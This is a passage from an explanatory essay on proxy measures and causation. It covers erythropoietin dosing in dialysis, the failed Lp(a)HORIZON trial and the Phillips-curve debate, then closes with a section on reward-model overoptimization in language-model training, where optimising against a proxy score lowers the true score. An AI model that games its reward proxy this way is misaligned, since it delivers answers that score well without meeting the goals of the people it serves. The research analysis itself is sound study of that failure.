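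The C.E. DOSE trial in Italy assigned haemodialysis patients to 4,000 or 18,000 units of erythropoietin a week. This design could not fully separate the effect of dose from that of haemoglobin level, because patients on more drug usually end up with more haemoglobin. The doses also converged, because doctors adjusted them for safety whenever haemoglobin left the range from 9.5 to 12.5 g/dL. Saglimbene, Palmer and colleagues (2017), in *Low versus high dose erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in hemodialysis patients with anemia*, report that after a year the groups were receiving 8,770 and 10,337 units, and both averaged 11.2 g/dL. The investigators stopped recruiting at 656 patients, out of a planned 2,104. The hazard ratio for death or a cardiovascular event on the low dose was 0.95, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.37, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. The clearest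 difference was in transfusions, which 9% of the low-dose group and 5% of the high-dose group needed.

*A Randomized Trial of Strategies Using Darbepoetin Alfa To Avoid Transfusions* (Toto, Petersen and colleagues, 2020) compared a low fixed dose with doses adjusted to haemoglobin. Lau and Chan's summary, *Fixed low dose of erythropoeitin associated with similar efficacy outcomes* (2020), reports that a similar share of patients in each group needed transfusions, although the fixed-dose group received less drug in total. That is a good reason to use less of the drug when the aim is to avoid transfusions, but it doesn't show what caused the strokes in TREAT.

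Iron is another way to raise haemoglobin. Birnie and colleagues describe the PIVOTAL trial, in which generous intravenous iron reduced the need for erythropoietin drugs and improved outcomes compared with a sparing regimen. This fits the idea that large doses of those drugs do harm, but the iron may also have helped patients directly, independently of haemoglobin or drug dose.

The newer drugs look more promising as the second treatment. They stop the body from breaking down hypoxia-inducible factors, proteins that switch on the erythropoietin gene when oxygen is low. Patients then produce more of their own erythropoietin and don't need large injected doses. In trials with dialysis patients, one of these drugs, vadadustat, was no worse than darbepoetin within a margin that the investigators had set beforehand. But comparing two drugs at similar haemoglobin levels can't show whether the level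 itself affects patients. It is also a weak test of whether injected erythropoietin does harm, because it may do little harm at moderate targets.

Comparing different doses of a new drug still makes the effects of dose and haemoglobin level hard to separate, because the two move together. In *Randomized Trial of Lower-Dose Roxadustat Efficacy and Safety in Non–Dialysis-Dependent CKD-Associated Anemia*, patients who followed the protocol averaged 11.1 g/dL on the lower dose and 11.7 on the standard one. Illness will also make the records of these drugs harder to interpret. ConsultantLive's *ESA Hyporesponders More Likely to Receive Higher Doses of Daprodustat, ESA* reports that patients who respond poorly to erythropoietin drugs also received higher doses of daprodustat, another of the new drugs.

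None of these trials assigned patients on the same new drug to either a moderate or a near-normal haemoglobin level, the comparison that would most directly isolate the effect of haemoglobin. Even that comparison would work only if the drugs affected outcomes solely through haemoglobin, but they also switch on genes other than the one for erythropoietin. Investigators would also have to aim for 13 g/dL again, which would be hard to justify to patients after CHOIR and TREAT. Birnie and colleagues think new randomised trials of haemoglobin targets are unlikely.

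## Lipoprotein(a), a lever backed by genetics whose first large trial found no benefit

The genetic evidence on HDL was mixed, so the failure of drugs that raise it now looks less surprising. The evidence is much stronger for lipoprotein(a), yet the first large trial of a drug that lowers it also found no benefit.

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle made by the liver that is much like LDL but has an extra protein attached. Researchers think it promotes clotting and inflammation in the arteries. A person's level depends mainly on genes and stays fairly stable through life. About one person in five has a high level. According to CNN's *Experimental drug fails to reduce heart risks despite lowering harmful cholesterol*, people with the highest levels are two to four times as likely to have a heart attack as people with the lowest. Lp(a) is the proxy, and the goal is fewer heart attacks,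 strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

### What the genetic evidence predicted

A single gene, LPA, encodes the extra protein, and variants in or near it account for much of the difference in Lp(a) levels between people. These variants make a cleaner natural experiment than many HDL variants because they change the proxy directly.

Burgess, Ference and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Association of LPA Variants With Risk of Coronary Disease* that each 10 mg/dL of lifelong reduction in Lp(a) lowers the odds of coronary disease by about 6% (odds ratio 0.942). To predict the effect of a few years of treatment, they used LDL as a guide, because LDL has both genetic studies and drug trials. A lifelong reduction of 101.5 mg/dL in Lp(a) had the same effect as a lifelong reduction of 38.67 mg/dL in LDL. In drug trials, lowering LDL by that much prevents about 22% of cardiovascular events. If Lp(a)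 behaves like LDL, a drug would have to lower it by about 100 mg/dL to prevent the same share of events.

This prediction extrapolates in both the size and timing of the Lp(a) reduction. Most inherited variants change Lp(a) by less than a powerful drug does, although a few have large effects, so the prediction assumes that each further 10 mg/dL reduction brings the same proportional benefit. It also assumes that lowering Lp(a) in a 65-year-old with diseased arteries achieves the same fraction of the lifelong effect as lowering LDL does. Genetic studies of Lp(a) can't test that assumption, because inherited variants act from birth.

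Cardiologists knew it was an open question whether lowering Lp(a) would reduce events. ACC's *ALPACA* (2025) quotes Daniel Rader calling it "one of the biggest questions in cardiovascular medicine."

### The Lp(a)HORIZON trial

Pelacarsen is a short strand of synthetic genetic material that reduces the liver's production of Lp(a). Its makers tested it in Lp(a)HORIZON, a trial of 8,323 patients in 42 countries who had cardiovascular disease and an Lp(a) level of at least 70 mg/dL. According to Blaha (2026), in *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)*, the investigators planned to continue until 993 patients had suffered a main event, meaning cardiovascular death, a heart attack, a stroke or an urgent procedure to reopen a heart artery. That many events would give the trial about an 80% chance of detecting a true 16% reduction in these events.

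The cardiologist Steven Nissen presented the results in November 2026. Pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by about 78%. After a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of the 4,157 patients on pelacarsen had had a main event, compared with 12.1% of the 4,165 on placebo, as HealthDay's *AHA* (2026) reports. The investigators had also planned a separate comparison of patients who started at 90 mg/dL or more, who should have benefited most if Lp(a) was causing the harm. Among these patients, 12.3% of each group had an event.

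These percentages correspond to about 511 events on pelacarsen and 504 on placebo, which give a hazard ratio of about 1.02. The standard error of its logarithm is roughly √(1/511 + 1/504), or 0.063, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.90 to 1.15. (These are estimates from the event counts, not the results of the trial's own survival analysis, though the two should be close.)

The trial therefore rules out a reduction in events of much more than 10%. That excludes a benefit as large as the 15% from each of the PCSK9 inhibitors, but not one like the 6.4% from adding ezetimibe to a statin. If the true benefit were 5%, a trial of this size would have about a one in eight chance of detecting it. At the most favourable end of the interval, doctors would have to treat about 80 such patients for nearly five years to prevent an event in one of them.

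BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026) reports that 35.1% of patients on pelacarsen stopped taking it early, compared with 18.3% on placebo. Among patients who took their treatment without interruption, 11% on pelacarsen and 10.1% on placebo had an event. The Straits Times' *Trial failures of Novartis, Novo Nordisk heart drugs leave experts guessing* describes a further analysis that found no benefit among patients whose Lp(a) had fallen by more than average after three months.

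These comparisons are weaker than the main one, because patients who keep taking a drug may differ in health from those who stop. The same problem arose when analysts sorted kidney patients by the haemoglobin level they reached. Still, if the main comparison missed a large benefit because some patients stopped treatment, that benefit should probably have shown up among those who continued.

### How far the result was from the prediction

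After 12 months, the median Lp(a) level was 64.4 nmol/L on pelacarsen and 233.4 nmol/L on placebo, a difference of 169 nmol/L. Laboratories measure either the number of Lp(a) particles, in nmol/L, or their mass, in mg/dL. There is no exact conversion because the particles vary in size, but 125 nmol/L is about 50 mg/dL, so the difference was about 68 mg/dL.

The genetic estimate gives two predictions for a difference of that size:

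lifelong difference: 0.942^6.8 ≈ 0.67

late treatment, if Lp(a) behaves like LDL: 0.78^(68/101.5) ≈ 0.85

The trial should therefore have found about 15% fewer events, or between 12% and 21% given the uncertainty in the genetic comparison with LDL. The trial's interval narrowly excludes even 12%. Patients who stopped treatment could account for part of the gap. If the 35.1% of patients who stopped had received no benefit from the start, the average fall in Lp(a) would have been about 44 mg/dL and the predicted benefit about 10%, which is at the edge of the interval. That assumption is extreme, because many of them must have taken the drug for some time.

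The lifelong prediction of 0.67 and the trial's interval can both be right if late treatment achieves only a small part of the lifelong effect. Lowering LDL by 38.67 mg/dL multiplies the risk by about 0.55 over a lifetime and 0.78 during a drug trial, so on a logarithmic scale treatment achieves about 40% of the lifelong effect (ln 0.78 / ln 0.55 ≈ 0.4). For Lp(a), even at the most favourable end of the trial's interval, treatment achieves only about a quarter of the lifelong effect (ln 0.90 / ln 0.67 ≈ 0.26). The trial is therefore good evidence that lowering Lp(a) late in life doesn't reduce risk the way lowering LDL does, but much weaker evidence that Lp(a) has no effect on heart disease.

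### Explanations for the failure

Researchers have proposed many explanations, which fall into four kinds. Each makes a different prediction about other drugs.

| Explanation | What trials of other Lp(a) drugs should find |
|---|---|
| Lp(a) marks risk but does not cause it | No benefit in any group of patients, however far Lp(a) falls |
| Lp(a) causes disease over a lifetime, but lowering it late or in well-treated patients does little | Benefit mainly in people who have not yet had a heart attack or stroke, or whose other risks are poorly controlled |
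| The reduction was too small or too short | Benefit from drugs that lower Lp(a) further, growing with time and with the starting level |
| Pelacarsen did harm by a side route | Benefit from other drugs, even if they lower Lp(a) by the same amount |

#### A marker and not a cause

NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) raises the possibility that high Lp(a) is only a marker for something else that increases risk. If so, this would be a case of mistaken causal structure, like the barometer example.

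The view that Lp(a) does not cause heart disease is harder to defend than the same view of HDL. Poor diet or heavy drinking can't explain the genetic results, so the LPA variants would have to cause heart disease without acting through the amount of Lp(a) in the blood, for instance by altering a neighbouring gene. That is possible, but nobody needed to assume it before the trial failed. Nissen still thinks there is strong evidence that Lp(a) is a major cause of heart disease, and the cardiologist Donald Lloyd-Jones advised against abandoning it as a causal risk factor until there are more data from other groups of patients.

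Even if Lp(a) is only a marker, doctors could use it to select patients for treatment. In 2026 two American heart associations recommended that every adult be tested for it at least once. The cardiologist Anurag Mehta told CNN that it remains one of the strongest markers of heart disease risk, and a doctor who finds a high level can treat the patient's LDL and blood pressure more aggressively. Another cardiologist, Karol Watson, objected that the test worries people when doctors have no treatment for a high level. They disagree about how useful the prediction is, which the trial did not test.

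#### Too late, or in patients already well treated

Nissen suggested that the patients were older and may have reached a stage of disease at which lowering Lp(a) no longer helps. The cardiologist Roger Blumenthal likewise told NPR that doctors may need to start before the arteries have hardened badly. On this view Lp(a) does cause disease, but much of its effect comes from decades of exposure that a drug can't undo.

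Late treatment can't be the whole explanation, because LDL drugs do help patients who have already had heart attacks, so the two particles must differ in some way. The cardiologist Kausik Ray suggested in an interview (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*) that Lp(a) may make the deposits in artery walls less stable, whereas LDL makes them larger. If so, lowering Lp(a) might help mostly while a patient is still forming new, fragile deposits, which happens less when other treatment is working well. But as Ray also noted, it should then work quickly in those patients.

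The patients in the trial had well-controlled LDL and blood pressure, so Lp(a) might have done them little harm. Earlier statin trials are some evidence against this. Among statin patients in the lowest quarter for LDL, those with Lp(a) above 50 mg/dL had a 38% higher risk of cardiovascular disease than those with less (interval 6% to 79%). The association evidently persisted despite good LDL control, but such control could still have removed the effect of lowering Lp(a), since those trials changed LDL and only observed Lp(a).

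In a second failed trial reported at the same meeting, the drug ziltivekimab reduced inflammation in about 6,300 patients with heart and kidney disease but did not prevent cardiovascular events. According to The Straits Times, its lead investigator, Paul Ridker, also raised the possibility that the patients' disease was too advanced. He may be right, but researchers could say the same about almost any failed trial in sick patients, so the explanation needs a test in healthier people before it counts for much.

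#### Too small a reduction, or too short a trial

Nissen also suggested that Lp(a) may have to fall by 90% to 95%. David Maron, another cardiologist, suggested that the trial should have required a higher starting level. Whether a deeper reduction would help much more depends on the shape of the relation between Lp(a) and risk.

Suppose the true benefit of pelacarsen was 10%, the most that the interval comfortably allows. A 95% reduction from the trial's median starting level of 236 nmol/L would remove 224 nmol/L, about a third more than pelacarsen did. If each nmol/L removed brings the same proportional benefit, the total would rise only to about 13%. If instead each halving of Lp(a) brings the same proportional benefit, the total could reach about 22%, because a 95% fall is more than four halvings, while pelacarsen's reduction from 233 to 64 nmol/L was fewer than two. Both figures are best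 cases. If pelacarsen's true benefit was zero, both assumptions imply no benefit from deeper lowering either.

Lowering Lp(a) might also help only once it falls below some threshold. That threshold would have to be surprisingly low, because pelacarsen brought the typical patient to about 26 mg/dL, well below the levels that doctors usually consider high. Patients with larger reductions showed no benefit either, which also counts against a threshold, although few of them may have reached a 95% reduction.

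Trials of LDL drugs have found benefits within five years. Lowering Lp(a) may take longer to help, and Ray mentioned longer treatment as one option. But a slow effect fits poorly with his suggestion that Lp(a) affects the stability of deposits, which should respond sooner.

#### A side route

Pelacarsen might have had another effect that cancelled the benefit, as torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure may have done in the HDL trials. That effect would have to raise the event rate by about 20% to turn a predicted hazard ratio of 0.85 into the observed 1.02. An effect that large should be detectable in other ways, and NPR reports the suggestion without giving a mechanism. Serious adverse events were less common on pelacarsen than on placebo (37.3% against 41.1%), which shows no sign of hidden harm.

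More patients stopped taking pelacarsen than placebo because of adverse effects (20.6% compared with 7.5%). That is a problem for using the drug, but stopping treatment only weakens the intervention. It doesn't give the drug a second way to affect the outcome.

### What the next trials can show

Two other drugs in large outcome trials also block production of the particle, but they use a different kind of genetic material, small interfering RNA. BioSpace's *Novartis’ cholesterol-lowering medicine fails Phase 3, clouding Lp(a) horizons* reports that Amgen's olpasiran had earlier reduced Lp(a) by more than 97% and Eli Lilly's lepodisiran by nearly 94%. Results should come in early 2028 from the olpasiran trial, OCEAN(a), and in 2029 from the lepodisiran trial, ACCLAIM-Lp(a), which Nissen also leads. After seeing the full pelacarsen data, analysts at Leerink Partners cut their estimate of olpasiran's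 chance of success from 50% to 20%.

If either drug prevents events, it will be much harder to argue that Lp(a) is only a marker. But that would not show why pelacarsen failed, because the benefit could come from any of several differences. The new drugs lower Lp(a) further and have different chemistry, and according to Nissen their trials include more people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. Comparing patients within the trials would help separate these explanations. If pelacarsen failed because treatment came too late, patients without an earlier event should benefit more than the others, even when Lp(a) falls equally in both groups.

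If both drugs fail, it will seem unlikely that lowering Lp(a) further would help, or that some other effect specific to pelacarsen explains its failure. Lp(a) could still cause disease slowly over decades. To test that, investigators would have to lower it in fairly young, healthy people and follow them for much longer than five years. The trial would also need to be very large, because such people have so few heart attacks.

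## Unemployment and inflation, where no experiment can settle the question

A trial of Lp(a) drugs in young people would be slow and expensive, but investigators could run one. Nobody can randomly assign inflation rates to countries and compare their unemployment ten years later. Economists have to use historical records to judge what would happen if a government changed inflation or unemployment, and they still disagree.

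Much of the argument concerns the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be higher when unemployment is low. The economist A. W. Phillips described it in 1958, using British data from 1861 to 1913. His own curve related unemployment to the growth of wages, not prices. Benigno and Eggertsson (2023), in *It's Baaack*, give his fitted formula as

wage growth = −0.9 + 9.636 × (1/u)^1.394

where u is the unemployment rate and both quantities are percentages. On this curve, lowering unemployment from 10% to 5% adds about 0.6 points to wage growth, while lowering it from 2% to 1% adds about 6. Phillips thought that employers outbid one another when few people are out of work, but that workers resist wage cuts even when many are, so wages rise quickly and fall slowly.

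Later economists mostly left out the bend. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow suggested a version that implied a stable trade-off between inflation and economic activity. A government could then use higher inflation as a means to its goal of lower unemployment. American inflation rose in the late 1960s, and the government seemed to many observers to be making this trade, but the relation collapsed in the 1970s.

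### Lucas's argument

Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted the collapse in 1967 and 1968. In 1976 Robert Lucas turned similar reasoning into a general objection to choosing policies from relations estimated under earlier policies, now known as the Lucas critique. Applied to the Phillips curve, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms and workers make decisions partly on the basis of the inflation they expect.
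2. When inflation is higher than they expected, sellers mistake part of the general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products. They hire more people, and unemployment falls. Inflation that everyone expected has no such effect.
3. As long as policy stays the same, expectations stay fairly stable. Years of high inflation are then mostly years of surprisingly high inflation, and the records show low unemployment in those years.
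4. A government sees this pattern and keeps inflation higher on purpose. People come to expect the higher rate.
5. The surprise disappears. Unemployment goes back to where it was, but inflation stays high.

Suppose that unemployment equals 5 minus the difference between actual and expected inflation, all in percentages. If people expect 2% inflation, the records lie on the line

unemployment = 7 − inflation

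A government that chooses 4% inflation expects 3% unemployment, and at first it gets it. Once people expect 4% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%. To bring unemployment down to 3% again, the government would need 6% inflation.

A permanent rise in inflation from 2% to 2.5% fails in the same way as a larger one, because people come to expect 2.5%. The problem is therefore not a relation that changes at extremes, which the government could avoid by choosing a smaller increase. Only unexpected inflation ever affected unemployment, and in the records total inflation happened to move with it. The belief that steady inflation lowers unemployment was a mistake about causation. Unlike the atmospheric pressure behind the barometer, expectations change in response to the policy itself, and this effect couldn't appear in the records while the policy stayed the same.

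Forcing up a barometer's needle never changes the weather, but an unexpected rise in inflation does lower unemployment for a while. Because the effect is temporary, even a perfectly randomised one-year trial of raising inflation would mislead an experimenter. The policy would appear to succeed, but a government that made it permanent would lose the benefit. Goodhart's law describes much the same failure.

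The collapse of the curve gave Phelps and Friedman a great deal of credibility, but it was not a clean test of their argument because oil shocks also raised inflation in the 1970s. According to Benigno and Eggertsson, the usual explanation today combines these supply disruptions with rising inflation expectations.

### A curve that may turn steep

Economists responded by adding expectations to the curve. A simplified modern version is

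inflation = slope × tightness of the labour market + expected inflation + supply shocks

According to Hazell (2024), the consensus before 2020 was that the Phillips curve was flat, with a slope only slightly above zero. He and three colleagues had estimated from differences between American states that a fall of one percentage point in unemployment raises inflation by only 0.34 points. In *Revisiting the Phillips and Beveridge Curves*, Benigno and Eggertsson connect such estimates with the US Federal Reserve's decision in 2020 to put more weight on employment, partly because a flat curve made inflation seem a small risk.

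Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, then peaked at 6.2% in early 2022. The central bank now aimed to lower inflation by making the labour market less tight, which it can do by raising interest rates.

Benigno and Eggertsson measure tightness by dividing the number of job vacancies by the number of unemployed people. They think the curve is real but turns steep when this ratio rises above 1, so that vacancies outnumber unemployed people. Using quarterly data from 1960 to 2022, they related core inflation to the logarithm of the ratio and let the slope change at 1. They controlled for the previous quarter's inflation, supply shocks and expected inflation. The slope was 0.22 below the threshold and 4.12 above it, so doubling the ratio from 0.5 to 1 adds about 0.15 percentage points to inflation, while doubling it from 1 to 2 adds about 2.9. In a later paper, they report slopes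 of 0.52 and 5.35 for the years from 2009 on.

If Benigno and Eggertsson are right, the surge in inflation was a regime breakdown. Economists had measured a real relation in ordinary labour markets and wrongly assumed that it would hold in an extremely tight one. Much as in Phillips's own account, employers bid against one another for scarce workers. Benigno and Eggertsson also find that supply shocks affect core inflation much more strongly above the threshold.

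A straight line fitted to data from before the surge predicted inflation of about 2% throughout it. The bent curve came much closer to actual inflation, but Benigno and Eggertsson had fitted it to data that included the surge, so this did not test whether it could forecast.

The fall in inflation was a better test. With the slope that Hazell and his colleagues estimated, reducing inflation by 4.2 points would take 12.2 points more unemployment. Benigno and Eggertsson argued in 2023 that inflation could fall with a much smaller rise in unemployment. The vacancy ratio dropped from 2 in March 2022 to 1.2 in June 2024, mostly because employers advertised fewer jobs, and inflation came down without mass unemployment. But this could also have happened on a flat curve if supply shocks and higher inflation expectations had caused the surge and then faded.

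### How many labour shortages there have been

Between 1960 and 2022, the vacancy ratio rose above 1 in only two episodes, during the Vietnam War in the late 1960s and around the pandemic. The main estimate uses 251 quarters of data, but the quarters within each episode are far from independent because they share the same war or the same pandemic. Estimates using data that start in 2008 or 2009 include only the pandemic episode.

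Extending the record back 111 years adds three more labour shortages, during the two world wars and the Korean War. Inflation surged in all three, but the government also imposed extensive price controls, and Benigno and Eggertsson left these wars out of their regressions. Of the six major American inflation surges in those 111 years, only the one in the 1970s happened without a labour shortage.

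All five shortages accompanied a major war or a pandemic, which can also raise prices in other ways, such as by disrupting trade or increasing government spending. Five out of five is a striking record, but it isn't enough to separate the effect of scarce workers from the other effects of these events.

In the main data, inflation fell back along roughly the path it had followed upwards as the labour market loosened after 2022, but in the early 1970s it kept rising despite a loosening labour market. Benigno and Eggertsson attribute that continued rise to higher inflation expectations.

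The threshold's location is also uncertain. Benigno and Eggertsson say that the data don't determine it precisely and that it may vary over time. The ratio was already 1.2 at the end of 2019, when inflation seemed stable, but this is only weak evidence against a threshold at 1, because even on the steep part of the curve that ratio adds only about 0.75 points to inflation. In *Inflation Expectations and Nonlinearities in the Phillips Curve*, Doser, Nunes and colleagues (2022) estimated the number and position of any thresholds from data beginning in the late 1960s and found only a weak case for a bend.

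### Whose expectations to use

Beaudry, Hou and Portier (2025), in *On the Fragility of the Nonlinear Phillips Curve View of Recent Inflation*, argue that the bend largely reflects a poor control for expectations. They estimated the curve for 1988 to 2023 with two measures of expected inflation. One, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, is close to professional forecasters' expectations. The other comes from the University of Michigan's household survey. The table gives the extra slope above a vacancy ratio of 1, so zero means no bend. Each row keeps the controls from the rows above it.

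| Controls | Extra slope with Cleveland measure | Extra slope with household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation only | 4.05 | 0.01 |
| Supply shocks added | 4.00 | −0.25 |
| Jump in inflation allowed at a ratio of 1 | 2.38 | −0.56 |
| Previous quarter's inflation added | 1.26 | −1.84 |

With household expectations, no row shows any sign of a steeper curve. With the Cleveland measure, the bend is large at first but no longer statistically significant in the last row. Adding supply shocks makes almost no difference here, although the conventional measures of these shocks may miss much of what was unusual about the pandemic.

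Household expectations rose sharply at the same time as the vacancy ratio, while the experts' forecasts barely moved. Controlling for the forecasts therefore barely changes the original pattern. Beaudry and colleagues favour the explanation that supply shocks raised people's short-run expectations, which then raised inflation while the labour market happened to be tight. In their account, tightness still has a modest effect at every level, but the rise in expectations produces the apparent bend. The constructed example ended with a similar case, in which a hidden common cause made the recorded relation curve although the lever's own effect was linear.

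Between 2018 and 2023, households' inflation expectations typically differed from actual inflation by 1.3 points, compared with 2.9 for the Cleveland measure. A survey of firms, which set prices, also shows no clear sign of a bend.

Still, households may partly be reporting the inflation they have just experienced. If a tight labour market raises inflation, and inflation raises expectations, then controlling for expectations removes some of the effect the analyst is trying to measure. Using the household measure could therefore hide a real bend, while using the experts' measure could create a false one by missing a real rise in expectations. The records alone don't show how large either error is.

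The 1960s episode gives the bend somewhat more support. When Beaudry and colleagues looked at that decade separately, controlling for household expectations did not remove the bend. They give this result little weight because long-run expectations were not stable then, which makes the standard equation unsuitable. That may be a good reason, but it leaves them relying almost entirely on the shortage around the pandemic.

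Other economists support the emphasis on expectations. Hazell (2024), in *Comment on “The Dominant Role of Expectations and Broad-Based Supply Shocks”*, found convincing an earlier paper's claim, by Beaudry and colleagues, that a flat, straight curve still fits the data after 2020. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2025), in *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy*, conclude that unstable expectations and supply shocks together can explain much of the surge in inflation and its later fall, in the United States and elsewhere.

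### How much came from supply

In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, Bernanke and Blanchard (2023) examined the role of wages in the surge in inflation. If a tight labour market caused the surge, wages should have risen first and pushed up prices. Bernanke and Blanchard estimated linked equations for wages, prices and expectations, then calculated how much each shock contributed to inflation in each quarter.

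Most of the surge came from what Bernanke and Blanchard call shocks to prices given wages. Shortages of goods such as cars were the largest source in the second quarter of 2021, and energy prices account for much of the rise from late 2021 to mid-2022. The labour market contributed little at first, and reduced inflation slightly in 2020 and early 2021. Its contribution then grew, because its effects last longer than those of a jump in energy prices. A straight-line wage equation estimated on pre-pandemic data predicted wages during the pandemic reasonably well, so Bernanke and Blanchard saw no need for a curved one.

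These shocks came partly from demand. Bernanke and Blanchard attribute part of the rise in commodity prices to strong demand, and people stuck at home bought more durable goods just as factories were running short of parts. We cannot tell from Bernanke and Blanchard's result how much inflation there would have been if governments had spent less.

Benigno and Eggertsson attribute about two thirds of the surge in inflation to demand and one third to supply. They also find that supply shocks would have had no significant effect on core inflation without the labour shortage, so the two shares are not really separate contributions.

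The two pairs disagree partly about which wages matter. Bernanke and Blanchard use average wages, which rose slowly at first. Benigno and Eggertsson reply that a firm wanting to produce more has to pay the going rate for new workers. People who changed jobs during the surge got much larger raises than people who stayed, as one would expect if employers were competing for scarce workers. But some of them may have moved to jobs that made better use of their skills, which would have raised their pay even without a shortage of workers.

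The estimates imply quite different effects on inflation from the same rise in the vacancy ratio. In Bernanke and Blanchard's model, a permanent rise of 0.59 adds 0.7 percentage points to inflation after six quarters and 1.0 after twelve. On Benigno and Eggertsson's steep segment, a rise from 1 to 1.59 adds about 1.9 points in the same quarter.

They also measure supply problems differently. Benigno and Eggertsson use measures that economists had chosen before the pandemic, such as the gap between overall and core inflation. On these measures, the shocks of the 2020s look far smaller than those of the 1970s. Bernanke and Blanchard add the number of Google searches for "shortage", which they chose after finding that it explained inflation better than several alternatives. A measure chosen because it fits the surge is likely to explain the surge well. But the older measures probably miss something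 important, since Benigno and Eggertsson's model leaves a large part of inflation unexplained in the second quarter of 2021, the quarter in which Bernanke and Blanchard find that shortages mattered most.

Later work has not resolved this. *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2025), the published version of the study, keeps its main conclusion. Other recent work finds a bend elsewhere, in how prices respond to costs. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, presents data from Belgian manufacturing in which large cost shocks change prices more than proportionally. *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve* (2026), a study of the euro area, describes models that could explain this, in which a jump in costs shrinks profit margins and more firms change their prices at once. In that case inflation could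 accelerate even when workers are plentiful, and a central bank watching only the vacancy ratio would miss the danger.

### Comparing cities and countries

A country has only one inflation rate at a time, but inflation varies across its cities. Gitti (2023) estimated a vacancy ratio for American metropolitan areas and found a kink like the national one. To reduce the influence of local shocks, she used an instrument, a variable meant to change labor-market tightness without affecting prices in any other way.

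Beaudry and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 cities from 2000 to 2024. When they allowed only for permanent differences between cities, the extra slope above 1 was 2.86. When they also removed whatever was common to all cities in each quarter, such as national expectations and energy prices, the extra slope fell to −0.43, with a 95% interval from about −1.6 to 0.7. The ordinary slope was still 1.61, so inflation was higher in the tighter cities, but it did not rise faster above the threshold. Using both adjustments and an instrument of the same general kind as Gitti's, they estimated an extra slope of −7.6, with a standard error of 4.6, which is too imprecise to add much.

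This is probably the best evidence against the bend, since it doesn't depend on choosing the right survey of expectations. It has several weaknesses, though:

- The official data give vacancies by state, not by city. The researchers divided them up by population, and errors in this step matter more once they have removed the national movements.
- Removing everything common to all cities also removes any national effect of a national labour shortage. If scarce workers in one region raise the price of goods sold everywhere, the comparison misses it. Beaudry and colleagues accept that a bend could exist only at the national level.
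- Most of the observations above the threshold come from after 2021. The cities therefore provide 19 views of one shortage, not 19 shortages.

Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. Benigno and Eggertsson (2024) find a bent curve in major industrial economies since 2009. Yet according to Axios' *Top economists give clues on what's next for global inflation* (2024), Bernanke and Blanchard's international study found that tight labour markets "played almost no role in the inflation takeoff". Both studies cover a surge in which many countries went through the same pandemic and jump in energy prices. *Nonlinearities in the Phillips Curve in the Post-Pandemic Era* (2026), a preprint, extends the comparison between the United States and the euro area to the end of 2025. Longer records help measure the curve in ordinary times, but researchers will not have a new episode of labour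 shortage to study until another one occurs.

Unexpected changes in interest rates are the closest thing to an intervention in these data. Beaudry and colleagues used them as an instrument for the vacancy ratio in data since 2008 and got similar results. But these changes can also alter how much inflation people expect, and so affect prices without acting through the vacancy ratio.

The disagreement matters most if another large supply shock arrives when workers are plentiful. Benigno and Eggertsson's account implies that core inflation should then rise only a little if long-run expectations stay stable, so the central bank could safely wait. Beaudry and colleagues warn that waiting could let short-run expectations rise and keep inflation high. Economists would learn more from such an episode than from another decade of ordinary data, but the central bank's response would also affect what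 people expected.

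## Reward models in language-model training

Unlike economists studying past policies, developers of language models can repeat a training run with one thing changed and compare the results. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a neural network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred. The score is a proxy for the developers' goal, which is to produce answers that people would judge to be good.

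Developers optimise against this score in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, they leave the language model as it is, draw n answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the model step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-n is a form of selection, while reinforcement learning is closer to an intervention because the trained model can write answers that the original model would almost never produce.

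Researchers usually measure how far either method has moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all answers of p × ln(p/q)

where q is an answer's probability at the start and p its probability afterwards. KL is zero if nothing has changed. If a model starts out giving each of two answers half the time and ends up giving one of them 90% of the time, KL is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. For best-of-n, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n when no two answers tie, which comes to 0.19 for n = 2 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

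### A true score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well a goal is met as optimisation against a proxy continues. Human ratings of every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold scorer, in place of human judgement. They used its preferences to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those pairs. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

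The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the setup. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 147 answers, and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

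Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score took longer to fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

The gold scorer is itself a reward model, which limits what the experiment can show about human judgement. If both scorers wrongly gave higher scores to answers with a confident tone, training for confidence would raise both scores, and the curve would not show the failure.

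### What the shape of the curve can diagnose

Gao and colleagues matched their curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories. Regressional failure, or selecting for noise, gives a simple prediction. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each extra unit of proxy brings

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

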